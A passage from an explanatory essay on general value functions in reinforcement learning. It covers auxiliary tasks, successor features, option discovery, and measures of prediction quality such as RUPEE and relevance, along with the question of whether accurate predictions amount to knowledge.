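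The designer can avoid this by choosing a different target policy. If the GVF predicts what would happen if the robot kept driving forward, its correct values are the same whether the robot turns, brakes or sounds its horn. With off-policy learning, a turn gets an importance ratio of 0, so a successful escape doesn't count as evidence that there was no danger. But a robot that always turns in time gets little new evidence about what would have happened if it hadn't, so it could keep an outdated prediction indefinitely, like the minimiser at the junction.

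Frost Hollow avoids both problems because the wind blows whatever the player does. The cat experiments nearly avoided them, because a person moved the leg that carried the sensors. In these cases the designer can change the response without changing what the prediction is about.

### Two parts or one?

Someone could object that this distinction depends on considering the robot's parts separately. In a finished robot, a prediction above the threshold always leads to the same action. Nothing else uses the prediction, and the robot doesn't first conclude that a collision is near and then decide what to do. One could therefore treat the prediction and its link to the action as a single unit that both describes a coming collision and directs the robot to turn. Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations describe and direct at once in much this way.

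The token in Frost Hollow gives this reading some support. With the countdown, the token came on at three steps because the player needed three steps to reach shelter. If shelter had been five steps away, a sensible designer would have set the threshold at five. The token therefore means roughly "the wind will arrive within the time you need to escape", and explaining why the threshold is three requires mentioning the response.

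The countdown behind the token is different, because a value of 4 is correct if the wind is four steps away, however far away the shelter is. Moving the threshold from three to five would change the token at that moment from 0 to 1 but leave the countdown at 4. So the case for a single unit is much stronger for the token, or for the whole connection from prediction to action, than for the GVF's estimate.

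Even then, the unit directs because it includes the link, so calling the whole connection directive is consistent with the claim that an unused value estimate only describes. The two views would conflict if a prediction could direct anything before it had such a link, and sensory preconditioning experiments are evidence against this. Rats could learn that A predicted B, but they didn't respond to A by going to the food cup until B had come to predict food.

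## Experiments that use predictions to train or inform a policy

A Pavlovian controller links a prediction to a response a designer chose in advance. If an agent instead learns its responses from reward, a prediction can shape the features its policy depends on, serve as an input to the policy, or form part of the calculation that ranks the agent's actions.

### Training a prediction and then discarding it

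In a deep network, the early layers turn observations into features. Small output layers called heads then turn the features into a policy, a value estimate or some other output. An auxiliary task is an extra prediction with its own head. During training, errors in this prediction also change the early layers, which all the heads share. After training, an engineer can delete the extra head and the agent will act as before.

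A single shared weight can show the effect. Suppose a robot at a junction detects a sign, which gives an input of 1. A shared weight of 0.5 turns this input into a feature of 0.5. One head multiplies the feature by 1 to predict how bright the light will be. The policy head multiplies it by 2, which gives a preference $x = 1$ for turning left. The robot turns left with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is 73%.

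The actual brightness is 1.5, so the prediction was too low by 1. With a step size of 0.1, the correction raises the shared weight to 0.6. The preference rises to 1.2, so the robot now goes left 77% of the time.

No part of the robot took the light prediction as input, but learning the prediction changed the robot's behavior. This is close to a case that would weaken the claim under test. However, the change did not depend on whether light was worth seeking. If the policy head had multiplied the feature by −2, the same correction would have reduced left turns from 27% to 23%.

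### Controlling pixels to get better at mazes

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, the best-known agent of this kind. Its policy learned from reward using A3C, a standard method, and the same network also learned three auxiliary tasks.

The most unusual was pixel control, which divided the middle of the screen into a grid of 400 cells. The cumulant for each cell was how much its pixels had changed since the previous frame. For every cell and every action, the network used Q-learning to estimate the most change the agent could bring about. With 17 actions, that made 6,800 action values for each view. The target policies were greedy, like those of the Critterbot's control demons, but they never controlled the agent.

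In the second task, the network predicted from three frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Rewards were rare, so the researchers chose the training examples so that half of them led to a reward. This makes the network predict rewards far too often. Jaderberg and colleagues could accept that because the predictions only shaped features, whereas the same distortion in the agent's value function would have biased its policy. The third task trained the value function further on recent experience.

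UNREAL was tested on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional first-person game. In a typical maze, an apple was worth 1 point and the goal 10. The average score rose from 54% of an expert human's with A3C alone to 87% with UNREAL, and the median rose from 45% to 92%. UNREAL matched A3C's best performance in about a tenth as many steps on average. These scores come from the three best runs in a search over training settings, so a typical run would have done worse. UNREAL was less sensitive to those settings than A3C, however.

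On three maze levels, the auxiliary task of learning to control pixel changes worked better than predicting the next change, which worked better than reconstructing the current image. Reconstruction sped up learning at first but left the agent with a lower final score than plain A3C. The researchers suspect the score was lower because reconstruction made the network focus on irrelevant scenery.

Horde could not have benefited in this way because each demon had its own weights and the features were fixed. In UNREAL, learning action values for hundreds of cumulants helped an agent collect apples, and nothing in the results suggests that the agent began acting to change the pixels on its screen.

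### Learning which cumulants to predict

In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019), the agent learns which auxiliary predictions will help, so a designer doesn't have to guess. One network, with parameters $\theta$, produces the policy and the GVF predictions. A second, the question network, has parameters $\eta$ and produces the cumulants and, in the Atari experiments, their discount factors. The target policy is always the agent's current policy.

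Learning has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the agent makes several updates to improve both its policy and its predictions:

$$\theta_k = \theta_{k-1} - \alpha'\,\nabla_\theta\left[L^{\text{RL}}(\theta_{k-1}) + L^{\text{ans}}(\theta_{k-1};\eta)\right]$$

$L^{\text{RL}}$ is the loss for the main task and $L^{\text{ans}}$ is the error in the GVF predictions. The outer loop then changes the questions in whatever direction would have made the main task go better:

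$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \alpha\,\nabla_\eta \sum_{k=1}^{L} L^{\text{RL}}(\theta_k)$$

$\eta$ affects the main-task loss only indirectly. Different cumulants lead to different prediction errors, which lead to different features.

Suppose the light head in the one-weight robot predicts a learned cumulant $c$ with a continuation factor of 0. After one update, the shared weight is $u + 0.1(c-u)$, so raising $c$ by 1 raises the weight by 0.1. If a larger weight would earn the robot more reward, the outer loop raises $c$ because doing so raises the weight. The cumulant doesn't have to measure anything that the robot should try to get.

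In their strictest test, Veeriah and colleagues trained the shared features only on the GVF predictions, not on the main task. The agent learned optimal policies in two small navigation problems. On Atari games, it eventually matched the scores that IMPALA, a strong agent of the time, had reached after 200 million frames. Agents whose features came from pixel control or reward prediction learned almost nothing on Atari in this test. But training the features directly on the main task was faster.

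The method was sensitive to its settings. In one of the small problems, two questions were too few and 128 slowed learning. Looking only one or two updates ahead in the outer loop produced features too poor to learn a useful policy from.

When the main task and the GVFs trained the features together, the benefit varied from game to game. Among the ten Atari games where pixel control had helped most, discovered GVFs brought large gains over IMPALA in six, small gains in two and losses in two. No auxiliary task improved on IMPALA in every one of the 57 games. After training, the agent can choose actions without the question network or the predictions.

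### Recent results with auxiliary tasks

*Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) gives a simple demonstration of how a prediction can improve features. Each image contained zero to eight objects in random positions, and each action added or removed one object. The reward was 1 when the count equalled a chosen number and 0 otherwise. A network learned to predict the next image's representation from the current image's representation and the action. Trained on this task alone, it gave every image the same representation, which made the prediction trivial.

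When the network also had to predict reward, it produced nine separate clusters of representations, one for each count. Although there are only two possible rewards, two clusters would not be enough to predict what follows from each action. If the rewarded count is four, for example, adding an object earns a reward from three but not from five, so the network has to represent three and five differently. Similar reasoning separates all nine counts.

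Some auxiliary predictions are value functions. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent in a team learns to estimate every teammate's discounted future reward, as well as features of the teammates' motion. This is meant to keep information about the team in the agent's memory. After training, the agents don't need the part of the network that makes these estimates.

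Auxiliary predictions need not be GVFs. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a grid world to describe their own situation in a short text. The text gave the agent's position, goal, current subgoal and possessions, and whether its last action had brought it closer to success. The agent was never told its goal and earned a reward only for reaching it. In 60 tasks, the researchers compared it with an otherwise identical agent that made no such prediction:

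| Difficulty | Effect of predicting the description |
|---|---|
| Easy | Little difference, because both agents succeeded |
| Medium | Better on all 15 tasks, often by a wide margin |
| Hard | Considerably better on almost half the tasks, though scores were low |
| Hardest | Both agents failed |

The simulator supplied the correct descriptions, so the training signal contained facts that the other agent could not access. But being told about goals does not explain the whole gain. On a medium task that Nasir and colleagues examined closely, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal did much worse than agents that predicted only their position and last action.

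The label for progress came from the agent's own value estimate. The correct word was "closer" if the estimate had risen by more than a small threshold after an action, and "farther" if it had fallen by more than that threshold. So the value function supplied a word for a description while it was also helping to train the policy.

Auxiliary tasks can also do harm. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that predicting the next internal representation was crucial for learning in some environments and detrimental in others. Trading agents show a similar pattern. Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading*, applied the 2019 discovery method to simulated trading with real share prices from January 2024 to March 2025. These are the average annual returns for two of their four markets:

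| Strategy | Dow Jones | FTSE |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 12.9% | 5.7% |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 15.7% | 13.0% |
| Agent that also predicts the next reward or price change | 16.0% | 11.4% |
| PPO that also sorts market conditions into clusters | 17.9% | 12.2% |
| Agent that also predicts volatility | 18.2% | 14.3% |
| PPO with discovered GVFs | 21.8% | 19.2% |

Agents trained with two of the hand-designed tasks earned higher returns than plain PPO on the Dow Jones but lower returns on the FTSE. Agents that used discovered GVFs did best on both indexes. Orra and colleagues trained each learning agent five times, but every run used the same 15 months of prices, so the averages can't show how the agents would do in a different market. The simulation also assumed that the agent's trades never moved the price.

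### Predictions as inputs

An agent can also keep its predictions and feed them to the policy. The tokens in Frost Hollow were a simple version of this, with each prediction reduced to a 0 or a 1.

General value function networks use predictions as the agent's memory. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, so that earlier inputs can affect its current output. Normally those numbers can be anything that reduces the training error. In *General Value Function Networks*, Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues (2021) required each number to be a GVF prediction.

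Suppose a lamp flashes on every sixth step and the agent sees the same darkness at every step in between. One number in the agent's memory predicts the flash, with a continuation factor of 0.5 until the flash and 0 afterwards. Just after a flash, when the next is six steps away, the correct prediction is $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. It doubles at every step and reaches 1 just before the next flash. The network can compute each prediction from the previous one and the new observation, and the current value identifies the agent's position in the cycle.

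Recurrent networks usually learn by tracing each error back through many earlier steps, and they can fail if they trace back too few. Schlegel and colleagues found that their networks were less sensitive to the number of steps, and that one step was often enough. This may be because a GVF target already contains information about later events.

Driving is a natural application because steering depends on where the road is going. In *Learning Predictive Representations in Autonomous Driving to Improve Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Graves, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained GVFs to predict how far a vehicle would be from the centre of its lane and at what angle to the road. They then trained a policy to steer using these predictions as its description of the situation. In simulation and on a small wheeled robot, the predictions made learning more efficient and steering smoother. They also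 helped the vehicles handle roads they had not trained on, including some with damaged lane markings. Combining predictions at several timescales worked better than using a single one.

For the wheeled robot, the researchers used recorded data to train the predictions first and then the policy. The predictions were therefore already right or wrong about the road before there was a policy to use them.

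The same lane prediction can lead to different steering, depending on what the policy is trained to do. Suppose two cars are in the middle of their lanes, one on a straight road and one about to enter a left-hand bend. If both keep the steering wheel still, the first stays in the middle and the second drifts to the right by 0, 0.5 and 1.5 metres over the next three steps. The prediction is the discounted sum of the drift over those steps. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it is 0 for the first car and $0.25 + 0.375$, or about 0.6, for the second. A policy trained to stay in lane could learn to steer left in proportion to this number, and would begin to turn before the car had drifted. A policy trained to pull over on the right could instead learn to keep the wheel still and let the car drift.

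In both cases the prediction affects the steering continuously. But the prediction is a single number for the whole situation, not one for each steering angle, so the policy can't find the best angle by picking the largest prediction.

### Keeping the preference in separate weights

Successor features do allow an agent to rank its actions, but they separate what will happen from how much it matters. Let $\phi$ be a list of features, such as the numbers of apples and berries collected on a step, and suppose the reward is a weighted sum of them, $w^\top\phi$. For each action, the agent learns one GVF per feature:

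$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\phi_{t+2} + \gamma^2\phi_{t+3} + \cdots \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they can come outside the sum. The ordinary action value is therefore

$$q^\pi(s,a) = w^\top \psi^\pi(s,a)$$

Suppose going left leads to predictions of (2, 1), meaning 2 apples and 1 berry after discounting, and going right leads to (1, 3).

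| Weights (apples, berries) | Value of left | Value of right | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | Left |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | Right |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | Right |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | Left |

The four predictions are the same in every row. The agent goes left whenever the weight on apples is more than twice the weight on berries, so someone who knew only the predictions could not tell which way it would go.

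With ordinary action values, a change in reward can make estimates wrong across the whole environment, and the agent has to relearn them. *Predictive representations* recommends the successor representation, whose cumulants are visits to individual states, for sets of tasks in which only the rewards differ. The agent stores these predictions and combines them with the current rewards when it needs to act. It is somewhat less flexible than an agent that simulates the future, because it can only use the predictions it has stored. For example, if a new task rewards mushrooms and no stored prediction counts mushrooms, reweighting the predictions will not help.

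It is nearly right to say that the predictions describe and the weights direct, but the weights can also describe. An agent can learn them by fitting them to the rewards it receives, and they can then be wrong about the reward, just as the predictions can be wrong about the apples. The weights represent the agent's preference only if it uses them to seek reward, since someone could also use correct weights to choose the action with the lowest value.

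### Combining policies the agent already knows

Successor features have a limitation that the table hides. They predict what will happen under a particular policy, so new weights give the correct values of an old way of behaving, which may be a poor one for the new task. Generalised policy improvement gets more out of the old policies. The agent evaluates every policy it knows under the new weights, and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

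$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\; w^\top\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

Consider a robot in a corridor with an apple one step to its left and a berry two steps to its right. It knows one policy that fetches the apple and stops, and another that fetches the berry and stops. Entering a cell collects whatever is there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these are the predictions at the start:

| Policy followed after the first move | First move left | First move right |
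|---|---|---|
| Fetch the apple | (1, 0) | (0.81, 0) |
| Fetch the berry | (1, 0.73) | (0, 0.9) |

If the robot now wants both items equally, the four values are 1, 0.81, 1.73 and 0.9. The highest is for going left and then fetching the berry, so the robot goes left and picks up the apple. From there, only the berry policy promises anything more, and the robot follows it to the other end. It collects both items for a return of 1.73, although neither old policy would have done so. (Staying put at the start is also possible but has a lower value.)

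If apples become harmful, with weights of (−1, 1), the highest value is 0.9 for going right, and the robot leaves the apple alone.

The new policy can never do worse than the old ones if the predictions are exact. To see why, let $q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the highest value that any old policy gives to action $a$. Each old policy's value equals the next reward plus the discounted value of carrying on with that policy. Carrying on with the action that maximises $q_{\max}$ looks at least as good, so

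$$q_{\max}(s,a) \le \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, q_{\max}(S_{t+1}, \pi(S_{t+1})) \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\right]$$

Repeatedly applying the same inequality to the $q_{\max}$ on the right replaces it with the rewards the new policy collects, which gives $q_{\max} \le q^\pi$. The guarantee is weaker when the predictions are approximate, because an overestimate for a single policy is enough to determine the maximum.

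In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017) tested agents that moved around four rooms, picking up objects on the way to a goal. The rewards for different kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, and each change created a new task. Over the sequence of tasks, the agent that combined its old policies collected considerably more reward than an ordinary Q-learning agent, and more than an agent that reused old policies in a different way.

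### Turning features into subproblems

In all these methods, somebody designed either the features or a procedure tuned to one main task. Richard Sutton, one of the researchers behind Horde, has proposed an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", in which an agent would keep inventing its own features and goals. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk down the corridor until you reach a door".

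Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes a five-step progression. The agent constructs a feature, poses a subtask based on it, learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with that model. Planning can suggest new features, and the cycle begins again. According to the blogger galtay's notes on the 2025 talk, the agent would also rank its features and pose one subproblem for each of the highest-ranked, and each solution would consist of an option and a "sub-value function".

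A sub-value function resembles the value function of a control demon. If the feature is "near a door", it estimates how well each action helps the agent get near a door. The agent's overall goal is still reward, and approaching a door may not serve that goal at the moment. The sub-value function would determine the agent's movements only when the planner had selected the option for that feature.

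OaK was an outline when Sutton presented it. According to galtay, Sutton's progress ratings for its parts ran from "Seems done" to "Lots of ideas, but no specific proposal", and some parts depended on better methods for continual deep learning. In July 2026, Sutton and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. Its long-term goal, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026), is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. The lab's first research post was about the more basic problem of how a network can learn from predictive signals while ignoring noise. That problem relates more to OaK's separately learned step size for every weight than to its subproblems.

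### Wayfarer

Wayfarer, an agent from *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), already carries out something like the first three steps on Atari games. It has three networks that learn together. The first produces features that change slowly as the agent moves around. For example, a feature might be low in one room and high in the next because the agent rarely passes between them.

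The second network learns two options for each feature, one to raise it and one to lower it. The first option's reward is the change in the feature, and the second's is the negative of that change. If the feature goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9, the first option receives 0.3 and then 0.4, and the second receives −0.3 and then −0.4. Each option has its own action values and, when in control, takes the action with the highest value.

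The third network learns from the game's score. It estimates the value of each basic action and each option, and selects the one with the highest estimate. If it selects an option, that option controls the agent and has a fixed chance of ending at each step.

The game's reward, not the feature, therefore determines which direction is worth going, and Wayfarer learns how to go both ways. This resembles the tests in which a program let one control demon at a time run the Critterbot, except that here a second set of learned values determines when to hand over control.

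On ten games chosen for their difficulty, Wayfarer's median score was 69% of a human's after 200 million frames. It did better overall than two established agents that also learn from one copy of a game at a time, and about as well as DreamerV3, which learns a model and plays several copies at once. To isolate the effect of options, Lintunen and Machado compared versions with and without them at 100 million frames. Options multiplied the median score by 2.51 but the mean by only 1.21, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how one averages scores across such different games.

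In the detective game *Private Eye*, one option had learned after 6% of training to lead the player to a gun, a key item that takes about 600 correct decisions to reach with basic actions. In *Pitfall!*, the action values behind other options were good enough to get the player across a deadly puddle and over holes, but the agent never achieved a positive score.

Options also helped after the agent stopped using them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Wayfarer relied on options soon after entering a new room and shifted towards basic actions as the room became familiar. Lintunen and Machado suggest that it learned a more precise policy from the experience its options generated. If so, the options' values influenced the later policy by determining what the agent had seen.

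### Which influences count as use

The claim under test allows two kinds of use, which are choosing actions directly and training the policy that chooses them. UNREAL shows that the second kind needs a tighter definition. Its pixel-control values helped to train the policy, which would have been different without them, but a high value for "turn left" never in itself made the agent more likely to turn left. In a policy-gradient method, by contrast, a higher action value makes the policy favour that action more strongly. If every influence on training counted, each of UNREAL's 400 grid cells would have given the agent a goal of changing the pixels in that cell, which would be a strange way to describe an agent that had become good at finding apples.

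The lane predictions are a harder case. The steering depends on them from moment to moment, but they don't rank the steering angles. A prediction can therefore guide an action by informing the agent about its situation, while the policy that takes it as input alone determines which action is preferred.

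## Why an accurate prediction can be useless

It is hard to test GVFs by comparing each prediction with what happens, and preferring the one with the smaller error can mean choosing the wrong prediction. If a GVF only describes, this test should be enough, just as an inventory of a shopping bag is good if it matches the bag. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on what different fields mean by "representation", calls this kind of merit epistemic value, meaning a representation's contribution to knowledge, regardless of the actions that knowledge might support.

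### Comparing a prediction with what happened

The most direct measure is the return error. The agent makes a prediction, records the cumulants over the next $b+1$ steps, and compares their discounted sum with the prediction:

$$\tilde G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{b}\gamma^k C_{t+k+1}, \qquad \text{return error} = \tilde G_t - \hat v(S_t)$$

Even a perfect prediction can have a large return error. Suppose a sensor will read either 0 or 10 on the next step, with equal probability, and nothing the robot can observe reveals which. With $\gamma = 0$, the correct prediction is 5, which is off by 5 every time.

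White and colleagues divided the average squared return error by the variance of the returns so they could compare sensors with different ranges. The result is the share of variance left unexplained, which is 1 for a demon that always predicts the average. The correct prediction of 5 also scores 1, so a bad score can mean that the demon learned badly or that no better prediction was possible.

Both measures need returns from the target policy. If a demon's question is about driving forward for two seconds and the robot never does so, there is no return to compare with the prediction. In principle, one could give more weight to the few stretches of random driving that match the target policy, but a robot that goes forward on one step in ten, independently each time, will do so 20 times in a row only about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. The 795-question study therefore kept interrupting the robot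 for tests.

### Comparing one prediction with the next

A robot can instead check whether its predictions agree with each other from one step to the next. If they are correct, the temporal-difference error averages zero in every state. With shared weights this is usually impossible to achieve everywhere, so the projected Bellman error counts only the part of the error that the features could remove. For $\lambda = 0$ it is

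$$\text{PBE} = \mathbb{E}[\rho\,\delta\, x]^\top\, \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[\rho\,\delta\, x]$$

where $x$ is the feature vector, $\delta$ the temporal-difference error and $\rho$ the importance ratio. This is the quantity that GTD(λ) minimises, and it can reach zero even when the return error can't.

White later introduced a running version called the Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate, or RUPEE:

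$$\text{RUPEE} = \sqrt{\left|\,h^\top\, \overline{\delta e}\,\right|}$$

The bar means an average that favours recent steps. GTD(λ) already computes its second weight vector $h$ and the trace $e$, so RUPEE adds little computation and needs no test drives. The robot must sometimes take the target policy's actions, though. If it never does, every importance ratio is 0, so the trace and RUPEE both stay at 0, the same score as a demon that has finished learning. RUPEE also starts at 0, because $h$ does, so a low score early on doesn't show that a demon has learned anything.

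A low projected Bellman error does not guarantee accurate predictions. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) cites an example from 2011 in which the predictions that minimise this error can be arbitrarily far from the correct values.

The two-place track from Baird's example can show how this happens. The features are still 1 at the near place and 2 at the far place, so the demon predicts $w$ and $2w$, and $\gamma$ is still 0.9. Now let the cumulant be −0.7 for moving from near to far and 2 for driving off the end. The correct predictions are 1.1 and 2, and a weight of 1 would almost match them. Suppose the robot spends 4.9 steps at the near place for each step at the far place. The projected Bellman error is zero when

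$$4.9\,(-0.7 + 0.8w) + 2\,(2 - 2w) = 0$$

The solution is $w \approx 7.1$, so the demon predicts about 7.1 and 14.3. If both places counted equally, $w$ would be about 1.03. Patterson and colleagues emphasise that the weighting of states affects both the quality of the solution and whether learning is stable.

The measure also misses anything the features can't represent. If the only feature is a constant 1, the formula reduces to the square of the average temporal-difference error. Suppose an agent touches a wall on a tenth of its steps, and a demon with $\gamma = 0$ predicts 0.1 everywhere. Its errors average to zero, so it gets a perfect score of 0, even though its predictions don't indicate where the walls are.

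### An estimator that repeats the last reading

Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, argue that these measures can't tell useful predictions from useless ones. Their simplest example uses a signal that switches between 0 and 1 in long pulses, with $\gamma = 0.3$. One estimator repeats the last reading. Another rises before each pulse begins and falls before it ends, but it doesn't match the return exactly, and its return error is higher than that of the first.

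In a made-up example, a pulse lasts 20 steps, and returns are multiplied by 0.7 so that a steady signal of 1 has a value of 1. The anticipating estimator always gives 60% of the correct value.

| Moment | Correct value | Repeats the last reading | Anticipates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps before the pulse | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| One step before the pulse | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Middle of the pulse | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
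| Last step of the pulse | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total absolute error for the pulse | | 2.9 | 8 |

The repeating estimator is wrong only near the two changes, while the anticipating one is wrong throughout the pulse. But if the pulse were a collision, a Pavlovian controller with a threshold of 0.5 would get one step of warning from the anticipating estimator and none from the repeating one. Multiplying the anticipating estimator's output by 5/3 would make it perfect, but no rescaling would make the repeating estimator give a warning.

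This also happens with real signals. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* describes two learners that differed only in their features. Both predicted the elbow angle of a robot arm over roughly the next 2.5 seconds, using data recorded while a person operated the arm. The learner whose predictions followed the arm's movements had a lower return error than the one whose predictions anticipated them.

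One could reply that the repeating estimator isn't accurate when it matters, and in this example that seems right to me. Over the step before the pulse and the pulse's last step, its total error is 2, compared with 0.4 for the anticipating estimator.

But someone has to decide that those steps matter more, based on what the prediction is for. An engineer who only wanted to estimate how long the signal had been on could reasonably prefer the repeating estimator.

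### Touching walls in Minecraft

Kearney and colleagues then looked at what happens when other predictions depend on a bad one. They built a square pen, 30 blocks on each side, in the video game Minecraft. The agent received the image in front of it and a signal for whether it was touching something. It learned three predictions:

| Prediction | Target policy | Cumulant |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Reach out | Whether the agent feels a surface |
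| Touch-left | Turn left | The touch prediction |
| Touch-right | Turn right | The touch prediction |

They compared two versions over 250,000 steps, with 30 trials. In one, the touch prediction used tile-coded features. In the other, it used a single constant feature, which can't distinguish a nearby wall from open space. The other two predictions used the same adequate features in both versions, including 100 randomly chosen pixels.

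The constant-feature touch prediction accumulated RUPEE more slowly, so it was the better prediction by this measure. But it rose only after the agent had touched a wall and could already feel it, whereas the tile-coded prediction rose as the agent approached.

The damage showed in the predictions built on top of this one. The researchers averaged 150 occasions in which the agent approached a wall and turned left, which put the wall on its right. Touch-right rose as the agent turned when it was built on the tile-coded version, but with the constant-feature version it rose before the turn, and touch-left wrongly rose too. RUPEE was only slightly higher for the pair built on the constant-feature version, so it barely revealed the problem. The researchers could see the problem because the pen was simple enough to work out the right answers, which is rarely possible with a real robot.

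Strictly, touch-left predicts what the touch prediction would be after a left turn, because the touch prediction is its cumulant. This is true whether or not the touch prediction has anything to do with walls. Touch-left could therefore be right about that estimate and still be wrong about the wall, which is what the designers wanted to know about.

The constant feature was an obviously bad choice, made to produce a clear contrast. The experiment therefore shows that RUPEE can misrank predictions, but not how often it would do so with features an engineer might seriously consider.

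### Judging a prediction by its features

Kearney and colleagues propose looking at how a prediction is learned as well as at its error. They gave each weight its own step size, which grows when recent corrections to the weight point in the same direction and shrinks when they don't. A small step size suggests that the weight has settled, and a large weight means that the feature contributes a lot. They combine the two into a score, averaged over the active features:

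$$\text{relevance} = \frac{|w|}{\alpha}$$

For example, with a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.6 scores 60 and a weight of 0.05 scores 5.

Step sizes alone were enough to distinguish the two versions of touch-left and touch-right. They shrank over time when the touch prediction was good, but stayed at about 0.25 when it was bad. Late in learning, step sizes did not distinguish the two touch predictions themselves, because the constant feature's step size shrank too. The combined score still distinguished them because the constant feature's weight stayed small.

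This is a promising result from one small world, but the score seems to measure how well the features suit the question more than how useful the prediction is. Measuring the cumulant in millimetres instead of metres would make the weights a thousand times larger without making the prediction more useful. A demon could also have highly relevant features for predicting the temperature outside, even if no part of the agent needed that prediction.

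Kearney (2023), in *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel*, judges predictions by how they help a particular user. In one problem, an agent chooses whether to water a field. It earns a reward for watering in a drought and for not watering in the monsoon, but it can't see the season, only whether the crops grew. The agent can tell where it is in the seasonal cycle by predicting how long it will be until watering produces growth and how long until not watering does.

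Kearney used the error of the learner that chose the actions to adjust what two GVFs predicted. These predictions served as inputs to the action values, whereas the discovered GVFs described earlier shaped a network's features. In two problems with hidden information, the agent found predictions that worked about as well as ones an expert had designed. If watering earned the same reward in every season, the predictions about growth could be just as accurate, but the agent would have no use for them.

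### Whether accurate predictions are knowledge

Sutton and colleagues treat a GVF's estimate as knowledge, with its match to the defined quantity as the measure of its accuracy.

*When is a Prediction Knowledge?* compares this with a traditional view in epistemology that knowledge requires a true and justified belief. A stranger who correctly guesses the way to a café was lucky and did not know the way. Similarly, a GVF that outputs random numbers will occasionally match the return exactly.

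The paper concludes that accuracy is an important part of what justifies a prediction, but not all of it. Whether a prediction counts as reliable, meaning usually right, depends on which cases one includes, and nothing in the world settles that. The paper uses an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a driver sees a barn and correctly believes it is a barn, but the surrounding countryside is full of barn fronts with nothing behind them. The driver's eyesight is reliable for barns in general but not for barns in this area. A GVF's reliability similarly depends on the set of states over which someone tests it. The paper suggests looking at signals from inside the learning process, an approach later used in the relevance score.

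Part of this dispute is about the word "knowledge". In AI, it often means whatever a system stores about the world, which can be more or less accurate, while philosophers don't usually count a false belief as knowledge. Sutton and colleagues could accept that a lucky prediction is unjustified and still maintain that it has a definite standard of accuracy.

*Making Meaning* (Kearney and Oxton, 2019) raises a different objection, based on Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs. It distinguishes three elements of meaning. Sensation is the raw input, such as smoke. Perception relates one sensation to another, such as smoke to fire. Generality applies a broader concept to the case at hand, as when someone decides that the smoke comes from a campfire and so there are people in the forest.

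Kearney and Oxton argue that a GVF provides perception, because it relates what the agent senses and does to a signal the agent can expect. They argue that it doesn't provide generality, because it averages over all the agent's experience in similar situations. A GVF can predict a bump, but by itself it can't identify this wall as the one the agent hit ten steps ago. They conclude that predictions alone can't give an agent an ontology, a way of sorting the world into things and kinds of things, but suggest that a model relating many predictions to each other might.

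They acknowledge that some other theories of signs don't require generality. Their argument challenges the larger ambition of expressing all knowledge of the world as predictions. Predictions can still be judged by their accuracy, since a prediction of a bump can be right or wrong even if the agent has no concept of a wall.

### Useful, accurate and directive

A prediction's accuracy does not determine its usefulness. The countdown in Frost Hollow that ran backwards was badly wrong, but it helped an agent that could learn how to use the token. An accurate forecast of the outdoor temperature may help nobody. Usefulness depends on the consumer (the mechanism that takes the prediction as input) and its task.

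The truth condition doesn't depend on the consumer in this way. One step before the pulse, the repeating estimator gives 0 when the correct value is 1, and it is wrong by the same amount whether its output goes to a brake, a log file or nowhere. (Some philosophers hold that a representation's consumer also helps determine its content, which would make this separation less clean.)

An unused prediction can still be right or wrong, which supports the descriptive half of the claim under test. Usefulness is also a poor test for directive force. If an engineer connected the repeating estimator to a robot's brakes, the estimator would help determine when the robot stopped, but the robot would always brake after hitting the wall.

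## Testing whether a value estimate steers a trained network

The Critterbot's engineers knew that no prediction reached its motors, because they had written the program. Someone who finds a value-like quantity inside a trained neural network cannot as easily tell what it affects, because the network may have millions of unlabelled connections. If the quantity directs behaviour only when something uses it to choose actions, the first step is to find out whether anything uses it that way.

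### What a probe shows

Researchers usually start with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, a linear probe computes $w^\top h + b$. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ so that the output matches a known quantity, such as the return that followed. If the probe also predicts that quantity on new examples, the layer contains information about it.

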